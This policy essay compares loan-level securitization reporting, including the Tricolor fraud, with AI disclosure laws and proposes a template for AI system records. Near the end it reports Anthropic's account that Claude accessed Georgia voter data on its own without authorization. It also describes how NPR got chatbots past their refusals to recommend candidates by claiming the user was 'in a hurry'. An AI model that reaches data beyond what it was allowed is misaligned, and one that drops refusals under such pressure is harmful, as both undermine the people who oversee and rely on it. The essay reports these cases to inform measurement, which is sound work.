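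Interest rates also became a weaker signal of the missing fact. If a lender had accepted the riskier applicants all along but charged them more, investors could have inferred something about that fact from the interest rate. Using subprime mortgages issued from 1997 to 2006, Rajan and colleagues found that lenders increasingly set rates using only the variables they reported to investors, and that the rate became a worse predictor of default. A model fitted to loans from years with little securitization underpredicted defaults in years with a lot of it, especially among borrowers for whom the unreported facts mattered most.

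House prices are an obvious rival explanation, because a model fitted when prices were rising will underpredict defaults when they fall. The errors were concentrated among particular borrowers, but this favors the account of Rajan and colleagues only somewhat, since borrowers with weak finances also suffer most when prices fall. Default models have also failed in periods when there was hardly any private securitization. The change in lenders' behavior was probably one of several causes of the failure.

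Schedule AL reduces this problem by adding variables, which leaves a lender fewer unreported facts to ignore. It can't remove the problem, because a lender will always know something that the schedule has no field for. (An AI developer that regulators judged on a fixed list of test scores would have a similar reason to neglect everything else.) The deciding factor seems to be whether the reporting firm still loses money when a loan goes bad. European banks kept most of their small-business securities, which may be one reason their loans got better under a reporting rule.

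### Who checks the data

Regulators and investors have put several safeguards around the data, some of which apply to private sales under Rule 144A.

| Safeguard | How it works | Rule 144A deals |
|---|---|---|
| Warranties | The seller promises that the loans meet its description and buys back those that don't | Covered if the contract includes them |
| Rule 15Ga-1 | Firms publish the buyback requests they receive and what came of them | Covered |
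| Rule 193 | The issuer reviews the loans before the sale | Not covered |
| Rule 15Ga-2 | The issuer or underwriter publishes the findings of any outside reviewer it hired | Covered if a rating agency rates the deal |
| European DataWarehouse checks | Software looks for gaps and contradictions in each file | European deals only |

Warranties should be the strongest of these, because they make the seller pay for false data. In practice, sellers have paid slowly and only in part. In the largest settlement, Bank of America agreed in 2011 to pay $8.5 billion over the mortgages in 530 trusts created by its subsidiary Countrywide, about 2 percent of the $424 billion in loans the trusts originally held. Investors who waited often got nothing. In 2015 New York's highest court ruled, in *ACE Securities v. DB Structured Products*, that the six-year limit for bringing a warranty claim starts when the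 seller makes the promise, even if nobody discovers the breach until later.

Rule 15Ga-1, from 2011, is meant to expose lenders whose loans are repeatedly sent back for repurchase. Regulation AB also requires some of this history in the prospectus and periodic reports of registered deals. But a short list of repurchase requests is hard to interpret, because it could mean that the loans are good or that nobody has checked them. Before the crisis, investors usually needed a quarter of the votes in a deal to make its trustee pursue a claim, and they often didn't know who the other investors were.

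Rule 193 requires the issuer of a registered deal to review the loans thoroughly enough to have reasonable assurance that the prospectus describes them accurately in all material respects. The issuer decides how to do this and may check only a sample. The review will catch careless mistakes, but it is a poor defense against an issuer that wants to deceive, since the issuer conducts it.

An outside reviewer is better, although the issuer often hires it and decides what it checks. Global Lending Services, for example, agreed to the procedures in Deloitte's *Independent Accountants' Report on Applying Agreed-Upon Procedures* for a 2024 sale of car-loan securities, and remained responsible for the information it supplied. Accountants in such engagements typically compare a sample of entries with the loan contracts and report any mismatches. They don't give an opinion on whether the whole file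 is accurate.

A small sample can reveal widespread errors. If 6 percent of the loans in a pool are bad, a random sample of 100 has about a 0.2 percent chance of containing none of them. The weak point is the document the reviewer checks each entry against. If a lender has pledged one real loan to two investors, the entry will match the loan contract, so the check won't reveal the double pledge.

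The European DataWarehouse checks every record with software that can count the "no data" codes, flag a loan that matures before it begins, and compare this quarter's file with the last one. These checks give banks a reason to fill in their files, and doing so may improve their lending. But the software mostly compares a bank's data with other data from the same bank, so a false income that never changes will pass.

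### Tricolor

The most recent test of these safeguards is Tricolor Holdings, a Texas used-car dealer that lent customers the money to buy its cars. It filed for bankruptcy on September 10, 2025. Prosecutors allege that in August it had pledged about $2.2 billion of collateral to lenders and investors but had only about $1.4 billion, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *CEO, CFO, COO Charged In Connection With Billion-Dollar Collapse Of Tricolor Auto* (2025).

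Tricolor first borrowed from banks through "warehouse" credit lines, using its car loans as collateral. Once it had enough loans, it securitized them and used the proceeds to repay the banks. The indictment, summarized in the law firm Cadwalader's *Money For Nothing* (2026), describes two kinds of fraud. Executives allegedly pledged the same loans to more than one lender or securitization. They also allegedly had the fields for delinquency and last payment date edited by hand so that loans the company had already written off looked healthy. When auditors asked for supporting records, the company allegedly entered fake customer payments in its ledgers and altered the system records that showed which lender had a claim on each loan.

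Three of the four executives have admitted to fraud. The chief financial officer, Jerome Kollar, and a finance executive, Ameryn Seibold, pleaded guilty in December 2025 to charges that included securities fraud and destroying records. The chief operating officer, David Goodgame, pleaded guilty in June 2026. He told the court, "I knew that Tricolor was deceiving and defrauding the banks," according to Transport Topics' *Former Tricolor COO Pleads Guilty to Fraud Charges*.

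The founder and chief executive, Daniel Chu, has pleaded not guilty. His lawyers argue that Kollar has every incentive to implicate him and that two witnesses against him have admitted destroying records, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Revives Rare 'Financial Kingpin' Statute in Expanded Prosecution of Tricolor Founder* (2026). The judge scheduled the trial for October 19, 2026, but asked both sides to keep February 1, 2027, free in case he postponed it. Law360's *Ex-Tricolor CEO Says Feds Botched Warrants In Fraud Case* reports that in September, Chu asked the judge to exclude evidence from searches of his communications. There seems to be no verdict yet.

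The SEC (2026) sued Chu, Kollar and Seibold in August. It alleges that Tricolor raised more than $1.9 billion from ABS investors while telling them that nobody else had a claim on the loans. Tricolor allegedly still owed them more than $945 million of principal when it collapsed. According to Insurance Journal's *SEC Sues Former Executives of Collapsed Auto Lender Tricolor* (2026), Chu's lawyer called the suit a "rehash" of earlier allegations and said many of them were inaccurate. The guilty pleas establish that there was a fraud, but Chu's part in it and the dollar figures remain allegations.

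The most detailed figures come from an investor lawsuit described in Cadwalader's *Colorblind?* (2026). The lawsuit cites an analysis by the bankruptcy trustee, who found 31,408 double-pledged loans, with a reported value of $548 million, among those Tricolor had sold to its securitization trusts. Another 6,960 loans, with a reported value of $135 million, had no borrower and no car. Together, the two groups made up about 31 percent of the value the trusts should have received.

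### Tricolor's deals and Schedule AL

Tricolor's securitizations were probably all outside Schedule AL. Auto Remarketing's *Newest Tricolor securitization gets AAA rating* describes a $234 million deal that Tricolor sold to 20 institutions under Rule 144A. Tricolor Auto Receivables 2 LLC's *Form ABS-15G* (2024) lists the issuer of another deal, from January 2024, as an "unregistered entity". In their lawsuit over seven deals from April 2022 to June 2025, investors say the underwriters sold the deals with offering memoranda, which private sellers use instead of a registered prospectus.

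So Tricolor is better evidence about the other safeguards, several of which were in place, than about whether public loan-level reporting fails. The January 2024 form made public an outside reviewer's findings more than a year and a half before the collapse. According to the investors, an audit in 2022 found that Tricolor lacked the controls to keep its loan data accurate, and Tricolor obstructed another in 2024 so that the auditor couldn't finish testing for double pledging. The rating agency KBRA rated the top tranche of at least one deal AAA. In December 2025, it cut all 34 of its remaining Tricolor ratings to D, the grade for default, and withdrew them because it no longer had enough information (KBRA, 2025).

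Even the accurate numbers were less informative than they looked. The average credit score in Tricolor's last deal was 600, but that average covered only about 38 percent of the borrowers. The other 62 percent had no credit score, as KBRA noted at the time.

The investors allege in their lawsuit that JPMorgan Chase, Barclays and Fifth Third, whose affiliates underwrote the securities, did have loan-level data. According to the suit, the banks received files several times a month with each loan's account number, balance, payment activity and vehicle identification number (VIN). The investors claimed that a careful look would have exposed the fraud and that the banks ignored the signs because they were earning fees. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the suit and had not published his reasons by early July 2026, so these claims about the banks remain unproven.

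Loan-level data did help to end the fraud, after about seven years. In the summer of 2025, lenders noticed that the balances on some loans that Tricolor reported as current weren't going down, as they should when a borrower pays every month. On a secretly recorded call, the executives joked that Chu had calmed one lender by saying that real fraudsters "wouldn't be so stupid as to keep the same balances on there". Schedule AL has fields for both the balance and the delinquency status. If these had been registered deals, anyone could have compared the two with a few lines of code, although Tricolor might then have faked the balances too.

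### Would a public register have caught the duplicates?

Comparing loan-level files would have caught some of the loans reported in more than one deal. The car-loan template in Schedule AL, which the eCFR reproduces, has no field for the vehicle identification number, and its loan numbers identify a loan only within its own deal. But a loan that appears in two files would have the same original amount, starting month and car model in both.

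Suppose two unrelated pools each contain 20,000 car loans. If the amounts are spread evenly between $15,000 and $25,000, to the cent, and the loans cover 36 starting months and 50 car models, we would expect only about 0.2 matches on all three by chance. Real loans cluster around certain prices, so there would be more chance matches, but hundreds would still stand out.

A lender that expected this test could change the amount by a few dollars in the second file. A VIN would be harder to disguise, because someone could compare it with state records of car ownership. VINs would also help find the fictitious loans, whose cars don't exist. Publishing VINs would make borrowers easier to identify, so a register would have to keep the VINs confidential and reject any car that another lender or trust had already claimed.

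The larger gap is coverage. EDGAR has no loan files for private deals, and issuers of private deals in Europe don't have to send theirs to a repository, so a lender like Tricolor in Europe could also have sent each file to a different group of investors. The SEC also alleges that Tricolor pledged loans to banks and other lenders as well as to securitizations. To catch those duplicates, a register would need an entry from every bank and private credit fund that accepts car loans as collateral.

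## What must AI developers report today, and how much of it can a machine read?

The EU and California already require AI developers to report on their models, and New York will from January 1, 2027. Most of the reports are prose, some of it on company websites and some in documents that only regulators can request. Software can catch a car loan that a lender has pledged twice only if both files describe it in the same fields, and AI reporting has almost no shared fields. The main exception is the EU's database of high-risk systems, which companies probably won't have to fill in until December 2027.

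The tables below give the format of each report. "Free text" means the law lists topics and the developer writes about them however it likes. A "form" has fixed questions, though software may not be able to compare the answers. Only the EU database comes close to the tagged data that Schedule AL requires.

### Models and systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has separate rules for models and systems. Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that puts either one on the market or into use under its own name. The rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, took effect on August 2, 2025, but providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can generate text, speech, images or video.

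| Report | Who reports | Unit | Main fields | Recipient | Public? | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Providers of general-purpose models | Model | Design, size, training data, computing power, energy use, testing | Regulators, on request | No | Free text or a voluntary form |
| Documentation for customers | Providers of general-purpose models | Model | Capabilities, limits, inputs and outputs, how to integrate it | Firms that build systems on the model | No | Free text or the same form |
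| Training summary | Providers of general-purpose models | Model | Types, amounts and sources of data, how the provider processed it | Anyone | Yes | Form |
| High-risk database | Providers of listed high-risk systems, and public bodies that use them | System | Purpose, inputs, operating logic, status, countries | EU database | Mostly | Form, with machine-readable entries |

The Act lists what the technical documentation must contain but sets no format for it. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide that the Commission published in July 2025, includes a Model Documentation Form, which is the closest thing in AI law to a loan template. The form has set fields for the release date, the types of input and output, the license, the training data, and the computing power and energy used in training. It has two fields for a model's size, so a provider can give regulators a figure to two significant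 digits and give customers only a range, such as 100 billion to 500 billion parameters.

But the form is a document to fill in, not a data file, and providers don't have to publish it. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sees it only on request. Providers can also comply without using the form. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

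Providers must publish the training summary using a set template. They name their large public datasets, describe the data they licensed or collected from users, and list the top 10 percent of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. (Smaller firms can list fewer.) A newspaper can search this list for its own site, but other answers are too coarse to be worth comparing. For example, providers report the amount of training text as less than 1 billion tokens (short pieces of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle band covers a ten-thousandfold range, so two models in it may have been trained on very different amounts of text.

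### The high-risk database after the simplification package

The database covers systems for listed uses such as screening job applicants, judging creditworthiness and prioritizing emergency patients. The 2024 Act calls for the database's public entries to be easy to navigate and machine-readable. Entries for systems used in policing, migration and border control go in a restricted section, and those for critical infrastructure go to national authorities.

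The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the outcome of a simplification package called the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main rules for these systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, have until August 2, 2028, and the database doesn't cover them. The regulation didn't postpone the section of the Act that contains the registration duty, but it did postpone the section that defines high-risk systems, so companies seem to have nothing to register yet.

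The package also shortened the entry for systems that are meant for a listed use but that the provider has judged not to be high-risk, for instance because they only perform a narrow procedural task. The provider must still register such a system and identify the legal exception it relies on, but no longer has to summarize its reasons or list the countries where it offers the system. The EU justifies the change by saying that these systems pose no significant risk and that authorities can still ask for the provider's full assessment.

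That justification assumes the provider classified the system correctly, which is what an outsider would want to check. The public entry will now resemble a car-loan record that shows the lender made an exception to its rules but not why. Removing the summary also saves the provider little work, since it must write the full assessment anyway.

The European Union's package also lets bodies that protect fundamental rights get AI documentation from market regulators in a machine-readable format. But it removed the European Commission's power to impose a common template for the plans that providers must make to monitor high-risk systems after release. The Commission will instead publish a voluntary template by September 2027. Smaller companies will get a simplified form for technical documentation.

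### California and New York

California has two disclosure laws, both in effect since January 1, 2026. SB 53 covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times the EU's rule of thumb. Some of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. AB 2013 covers the training data of generative AI, with no minimum size. New York's RAISE Act mostly follows SB 53.

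| Report | Who reports | Unit | Main fields | Recipient | Public? | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 transparency report | Frontier developers | Model | Release date, languages, output types, intended uses, restrictions; large developers add risk assessments | Developer's website | Yes, with redactions | Free text |
| SB 53 safety framework | Large frontier developers | Company | How it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks | Developer's website | Yes, with redactions | Free text |
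| SB 53 incident report | Frontier developers | Incident | Date, description, why it qualifies, whether it involved internal use | State emergency office | No | Short statement |
| SB 53 internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Company's internal use of its models | Assessments of catastrophic risk | State emergency office | No | Free text |
| AB 2013 data summary | Developers of generative AI for the public | System or service | 12 items on training data | Developer's website | Yes | Free text |
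| RAISE Act reports, from 2027 | Frontier developers | Model, company or incident | Much as in SB 53, plus the company's identity and contacts | Developer's website and a state office | Partly | Mostly free text |

Some of the facts in an SB 53 transparency report, such as the release date and the list of languages, would be as easy to tag as the interest rate on a car loan. But a developer can meet the requirement by putting the facts anywhere in a longer document, such as the safety report it already publishes with a new model. This saves developers from writing anything twice, but a researcher who wants to know which frontier models can generate video has to read each developer's document. The researcher also has to find each document first, because California has no equivalent of EDGAR, which keeps all the files in one place.

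AB 2013 requires more detail, but only about data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the required items, which include the sources of the data, summary statistics, how the developer cleaned the data, and whether it contains copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data. The paper distinguishes these descriptions from access to the data itself, such as a search tool that would tell a novelist whether a particular book was in the training set. AB 2013 requires only descriptions, which are the equivalent of pool-level data in the mortgage market. A developer can truthfully disclose that its data includes copyrighted books without telling a novelist whether hers is among them.

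New York's law started out quite different from California's SB 53, but its final version borrowed much of SB 53's text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The bill text from the New York State Senate sets the same $500 million threshold for large developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that this threshold replaced a test based on computing power. The governor signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by the law firm Wiley. New York's deadline for reporting a serious safety incident is 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days.

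New York now also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The statement identifies the company and reveals little about its models. The office within the department that receives it can adopt rules to implement the act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. If that power extends to the format of reports, which seems likely but is untested, New York could introduce a template without a new law. The department also supervises banks and insurers, so the office should be familiar with reporting templates.

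Other states may follow. Illinois lawmakers passed a bill that would impose similar duties on frontier developers, and it was awaiting the governor's decision in June, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026).

### The federal standard

A national standard could replace these state rules, but work on one seems not to have begun. In an executive order signed on December 11, 2025, President Trump told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, to start a proceeding to consider national reporting rules for AI models (Federal Register, 2025). Those rules would override conflicting state laws. *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says* (Roy, 2025) reports that the chairman, Brendan Carr, said the FCC would start the proceeding.

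The FCC's 90-day deadline starts only when the Commerce Department publishes a list of state AI laws that it considers too burdensome. Commerce was due to publish it by March 11, 2026. In April, neither agency responded to questions for Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). Andy Jung wrote in a June commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) that Commerce still had not published the list and that the delay had left the FCC "in limbo". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a November 29 review of federal moves against state AI laws, mentions neither a list nor an FCC proceeding. The FCC did open an inquiry into overriding state AI laws in September 2025, before the order. California's attorney general and 23 others opposed it, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes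 FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

Even if the FCC acts, it might not produce anything like Schedule AL. The order doesn't require a machine-readable format, and it directs Commerce to identify state laws that unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information. So it seems meant to limit state reporting at least as much as to standardize it.

Congress is the more likely source of a national rule. According to Broadband Breakfast, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would stop states from adding obligations for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting states keep stricter rules. Whichever version passes, any template New York writes in the meantime might not last.

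### Model cards, system cards and questionnaires

Developers publish more than the law requires. In 2019 Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that describes a model's intended uses, training data and test results, including results for different groups of people. The leading AI companies now usually release each major model with a longer system card that covers safety tests and safeguards. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was about 120 pages long.

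System cards are the best public source on many models, but developers choose which tests to include and how to run them. For example, OpenAI has reported scores on only 477 of the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified because it couldn't run the other 23 on its own systems. A model that solves 375 tasks would score 78.6 percent by OpenAI's count, but 75 percent if the developer counted the missing 23 as failures. A careful reader may notice the footnote about the missing tasks, but a program that collects percentages from PDFs probably won't.

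Some model cards are partly machine-readable. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models that anyone can download, a card can begin with tags naming the model's license, its languages, its training datasets and the model it was adapted from. A program can therefore list every model whose developer tagged it as a version of Llama. But the tags are optional, and many developers leave them out.

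The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a voluntary reporting scheme for organizations that develop advanced AI. The scheme grew out of the Hiroshima Process, an effort by the G7 countries to agree on a code of conduct. Participants answer a common questionnaire on topics such as how they identify risks, handle incidents and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes their answers. About 20 organizations took part in the first round in 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

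The shared questions make it easier to compare two companies' answers. But the answers are short essays about each company as a whole, so a customer can learn how a company says it tests its models, but not whether the model the customer is about to buy passed.

### Formats that software can read

The technology for machine-readable AI reports already exists. Software companies use standard files, called software bills of materials, to list the components of a program so that customers can check them for known security flaws. The two main formats now have fields for AI:

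- SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added profiles for AI models and datasets in 2024. They have fields for the type of model, how the developer trained it, its limitations, its energy use and a safety risk rating with four levels.
- CycloneDX, from the security nonprofit OWASP, has had a model-card section since 2023. It has fields for the datasets, design, performance, intended uses and known limitations.

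Both can also record a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A report could use one to identify the exact weights it describes.

But neither format ensures that two developers mean the same thing by their entries. In SPDX, the developer chooses the name of each performance measure as well as its value. Two companies might describe how often their models refuse harmful requests like this, in simplified form:

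```json
{"metric": "refusal_rate", "value": "0.97"}
{"metric": "safety_score", "value": "97"}
```

A program can read both lines but cannot determine whether they measure the same thing. Even if both companies used the name "refusal_rate", they might have tested different requests. SIFMA's proposal to let mortgage issuers define their own fields would have the same weakness. Schedule AL avoids it by setting one meaning for each code.

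Some researchers are working on machine-readable formats for test results. Every Eval Ever, which the EvalEval Coalition launched in 2026, offers a shared format that records who ran a test, on which model, with what settings and on what scale. Software could then check whether two scores that look alike came from different settings. Inspect, an open-source testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, also saves its results as structured logs.

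No AI law in the tables requires any of these formats. They are still useful because regulators could build a template from them, as the SEC did with the mortgage industry's own data standards. But AI regulators have less to borrow so far, because researchers still disagree about what many AI tests measure.

### What the transparency indices found

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is the best-known measure of what developers disclose. Its third edition, from December 2025, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how they built their main model, the model's properties, and how people use it. A company gets a point for each indicator that its public information satisfies. Companies could submit their own reports, and the researchers collected information on those that didn't.

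| Company | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Writer | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| Amazon | 39 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Meta | 31 |
| Alibaba | 26 |
| Mistral | 18 |
| Midjourney | 14 |
| xAI | 14 |

The average score was just under 41, down from 58 in 2024. Some of that fall comes from changes to the index, since the researchers added harder indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, drops that seem too large for the new indicators alone to explain. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and what happened after release.

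IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, although IBM sells mainly to other companies, which may value documentation more than consumers do. The index came out weeks before SB 53 and AB 2013 took effect, so it can't show whether these new laws work. It also gives no credit for format, so a fact in a PDF footnote earns the same point as one in a tagged file.

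The 2025 AI Agent Index, published in February 2026, covers agents rather than models. An agent is an AI system that can take a series of actions, such as browsing websites or editing files, with limited supervision. Staufer and colleagues picked 30 prominent agents, filled in 45 fields about each from public information, and invited the developers to correct the entries. They didn't calculate an overall score.

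They found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information on outside testing for 23. Only four of the 13 most autonomous agents came with any safety tests of the agent itself. The other nine may be built on well-documented models, but testing how a model answers questions gives only limited information about what it will do with access to someone's email account and a web browser.

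The index is also the closest thing to a set of AI records in a common template, and outsiders had to compile it by hand. It has 1,350 entries, 45 fields for each of 30 agents, while the file for a large pool of car loans has millions.

### What falls outside

The earlier example of a hospital that built a triage assistant on a rented model shows how much the rules leave out. The EU lists emergency triage as high-risk, so the hospital would count as a provider and have to register the assistant once the rules apply. But an assistant already in use by December 2027 is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterward, and systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

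In California the hospital would probably file nothing, because SB 53 applies to companies that train frontier models and AB 2013 applies to systems for members of the public. AB 2013's definition of the public excludes a hospital's medical staff. The company that supplied the model may have published a long report on it, but that report wouldn't cover the assistant.

Most of the public reports are also not due until a model reaches someone outside the company. The EU's model rules generally start when a provider puts a model on the market, and they exempt purely internal uses that neither affect outsiders' rights nor support a product for outsiders. California's SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer makes a frontier model available to a third party. A company could therefore use a new model for months to write its software or run its experiments before publishing anything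 about it. SB 53 partly closes this gap by requiring large developers to send summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use to the state, normally every three months, but the public can't see them.

Size thresholds leave out more models than one might expect. A common estimate of the computing power needed for training is six operations per parameter per token. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of the Llama models that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

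6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

That is well above the EU's rule of thumb but less than half of California's 10²⁶, so SB 53 wouldn't cover it. Developers are also getting better results from less computing power, so a fixed threshold will exempt increasingly capable models. The $500 million revenue test exempts smaller companies from California's heaviest duties even if their models are just as powerful.

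Research exemptions are narrower. The EU exempts pre-release testing and models and systems built solely for scientific research. According to a BillTrack50 bill summary, New York's exceptions appear to cover academic research and the state's Empire AI research consortium. These exemptions make sense for a university project that stays in the lab, but a research model can spread if its creators post the weights online.

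The EU partly exempts models with freely downloadable weights. If the license is open enough and the provider publishes the weights and basic information about the model, the provider can skip the technical documentation and the documentation for customers, but it must still publish the training summary. The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. California has no such exemption, so a frontier developer that posts its weights must still publish a transparency report.

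In both California and the EU, the report describes the model as the developer released it. Anyone who downloads the model can retrain it, remove its safeguards and run the altered version on their own computers, usually without using enough computing power to count as the developer of a new model. The original developer may not know the altered version exists, and neither SB 53 nor the EU's model rules would normally require anyone to report on it.

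## What would the AI counterpart of a loan record contain?

Each row in a loan file represents one contract between a lender and a borrower. The right unit for an AI file is less obvious. A row could describe a model's weights, a product built on them, one way of accessing that product, or a single customer's deployment, and the same test can give a different result for each.

### What one record should describe

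In October 2026 the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good published a test of how seven AI products answered voters' questions. About 13.9 percent of answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent could have led someone to miss a deadline or skip a required step (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). Anthropic's Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten.

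In NPR's story on the test, McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the researchers ran part of the test through an API, an interface that lets software send requests straight to a model. The nonprofit replied that it had separately compared Claude's API and web answers and found them comparable, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). Fortune (2024) reported a similar complaint from Meta, whose spokesman called an election test "meaningless" because it didn't exactly mirror what a person would see in a chatbot.

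The way a tester reaches a model can affect its scores. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, asked seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the same questions through both the API and the chat website. Across nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. On a test of whether a model sides with whoever is asking, the gap for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 28.4 points. Some rankings also changed. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3 Instant through the API, 92.8 percent to 91.5, but lost on the website, 90.8 to 93.9.

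The chat products usually did worse than the API, which counts against Anthropic's objection but doesn't refute it. Wang and colleagues switched off web search and other tools where they could, and Anthropic's election safeguards probably depend partly on tools. The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) describes a plan to connect the chatbot to a database of official voting information. The researchers also couldn't confirm that each website ran the same version of the model as the API.

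Outsiders can't easily reconstruct a chat product from the API. When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated copies of the chatbots' hidden instructions to their API requests, the average size of the accuracy gap fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. (These are averages of absolute differences, so they are larger than the 3.4 above.) Information sources can differ too. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) requested product recommendations from Gemini and found 661 different web domains in the API's responses and 376 in the consumer interface's.

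Even on a single website, different users can get different answers to the same question. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, which explains the company's chatbot audits, lists subscription tier, location, language and earlier conversations among the factors that can change an answer. In the voting test, 32 percent of the Spanish questions got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English.

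The most practical unit to report on is a configuration that many users share. Each configuration is one version of a model with its standard instructions, tools and filters, offered through one product or interface. It would have its own system record, linked to a model record that the developer files once. The hospital in the earlier example would file a system record for its triage assistant and link it to the record for the model it rents. A company that offers four models through a chat website, a coding tool and an API would file four model records and up to 12 system records. System records would leave out individual users' settings but should include whether the system remembers earlier conversations.

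### Three kinds of field

Some fields would hold facts of record, which the developer or deployer can look up. Others would hold measured properties, which exist only because someone ran a test. The rest would hold events, such as incidents and withdrawals. Here is an invented record for a chatbot that a county uses to answer voters' questions:

| Field | Entry | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | County Voter Help 2.3 | Fact of record |
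| Base model | Model M, August 14, 2026 version | Fact of record |
| Access path | Chat window on the county website | Fact of record |
| Release date | September 30, 2026 | Fact of record |
| Training cut-off | January 2026 | Fact of record |
| Permitted tools | Official polling-place database; no web search | Fact of record |
| Fingerprint of instructions | 9f3a… | Fact of record |
| Correct answers on voting rules | 80% of 500 questions | Measured property |
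| Refusals to recommend a candidate | 97% of 300 requests | Measured property |
| Harmful answers on a hazard test | Not tested | Measured property |
| Incidents | October 12: wrong registration deadline; confirmed | Event |
| Withdrawals | Version 2.2, on September 30 | Event |

The facts of record are the closest to fields in a loan file, though they still need definitions. "Training cut-off", for example, could mean the latest date in the main training data or in any data the developer used afterward. Anyone can check a product's release date, but Shen and colleagues explain that facts about training data are very hard to verify by questioning the model. A model can memorize a document and still not reproduce it, and no answer from the model can establish whether people consented to the use of their data.

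AI incidents resemble missed loan payments, but a payment has a due date and an amount, while people can disagree about whether an AI incident happened at all. *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* (Curi and Isenstadt, October 2026) reported that, by Anthropic's account, Claude had pulled the voter data on its own. State officials disputed the claim that it had bypassed a paywall, saying that anyone could get the data free from a public website, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (2026). A field that allowed only "unauthorized access" would record a disputed claim as fact, so it would be better to record the date, the system version and the company's account, with a code for whether anyone disputes that account.

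Incident counts also need a measure of use. A lender knows how many payments were due, so zero missed payments is a good sign. Zero incidents could mean that an AI system is safe, that hardly anyone uses it, or that nobody was looking for incidents. A percentage alone doesn't help much either, because a small share of a very large number can still be many people. For example, Anthropic told NPR that people asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about 0.01 percent of US conversations in one September week.

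### Why a test score is unlike a loan-to-value ratio

Lenders all use the same formula to calculate a loan-to-value ratio from the debt and the appraisal, though the appraisal involves judgment. An AI test score depends on many more choices, and testers often don't record them.

The wording of a request can reverse a result. When NPR asked five chatbots to recommend candidates in New York races, all five declined at first, a refusal rate of 100 percent. NPR then got around most of the refusals by saying that the user was "in a hurry". After two or three prompts, four of the five had given lists of candidates to users who presented themselves as liberal or conservative. OpenAI objected that the experiment tried to elicit a particular response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That is a fair point about refusal rates in ordinary use, but the refusal rate under pressure is a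 different measurement, and testing it requires applying pressure.

The software that runs the test also affects the score. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, was given scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on the same multiple-choice exam because testers used different software. For agents, the program that gives the model its tools can also affect results in ways that are hard to predict. On one test of research tasks, switching to Claude Code substantially raised the accuracy of one version of Anthropic's Opus model and lowered that of another.

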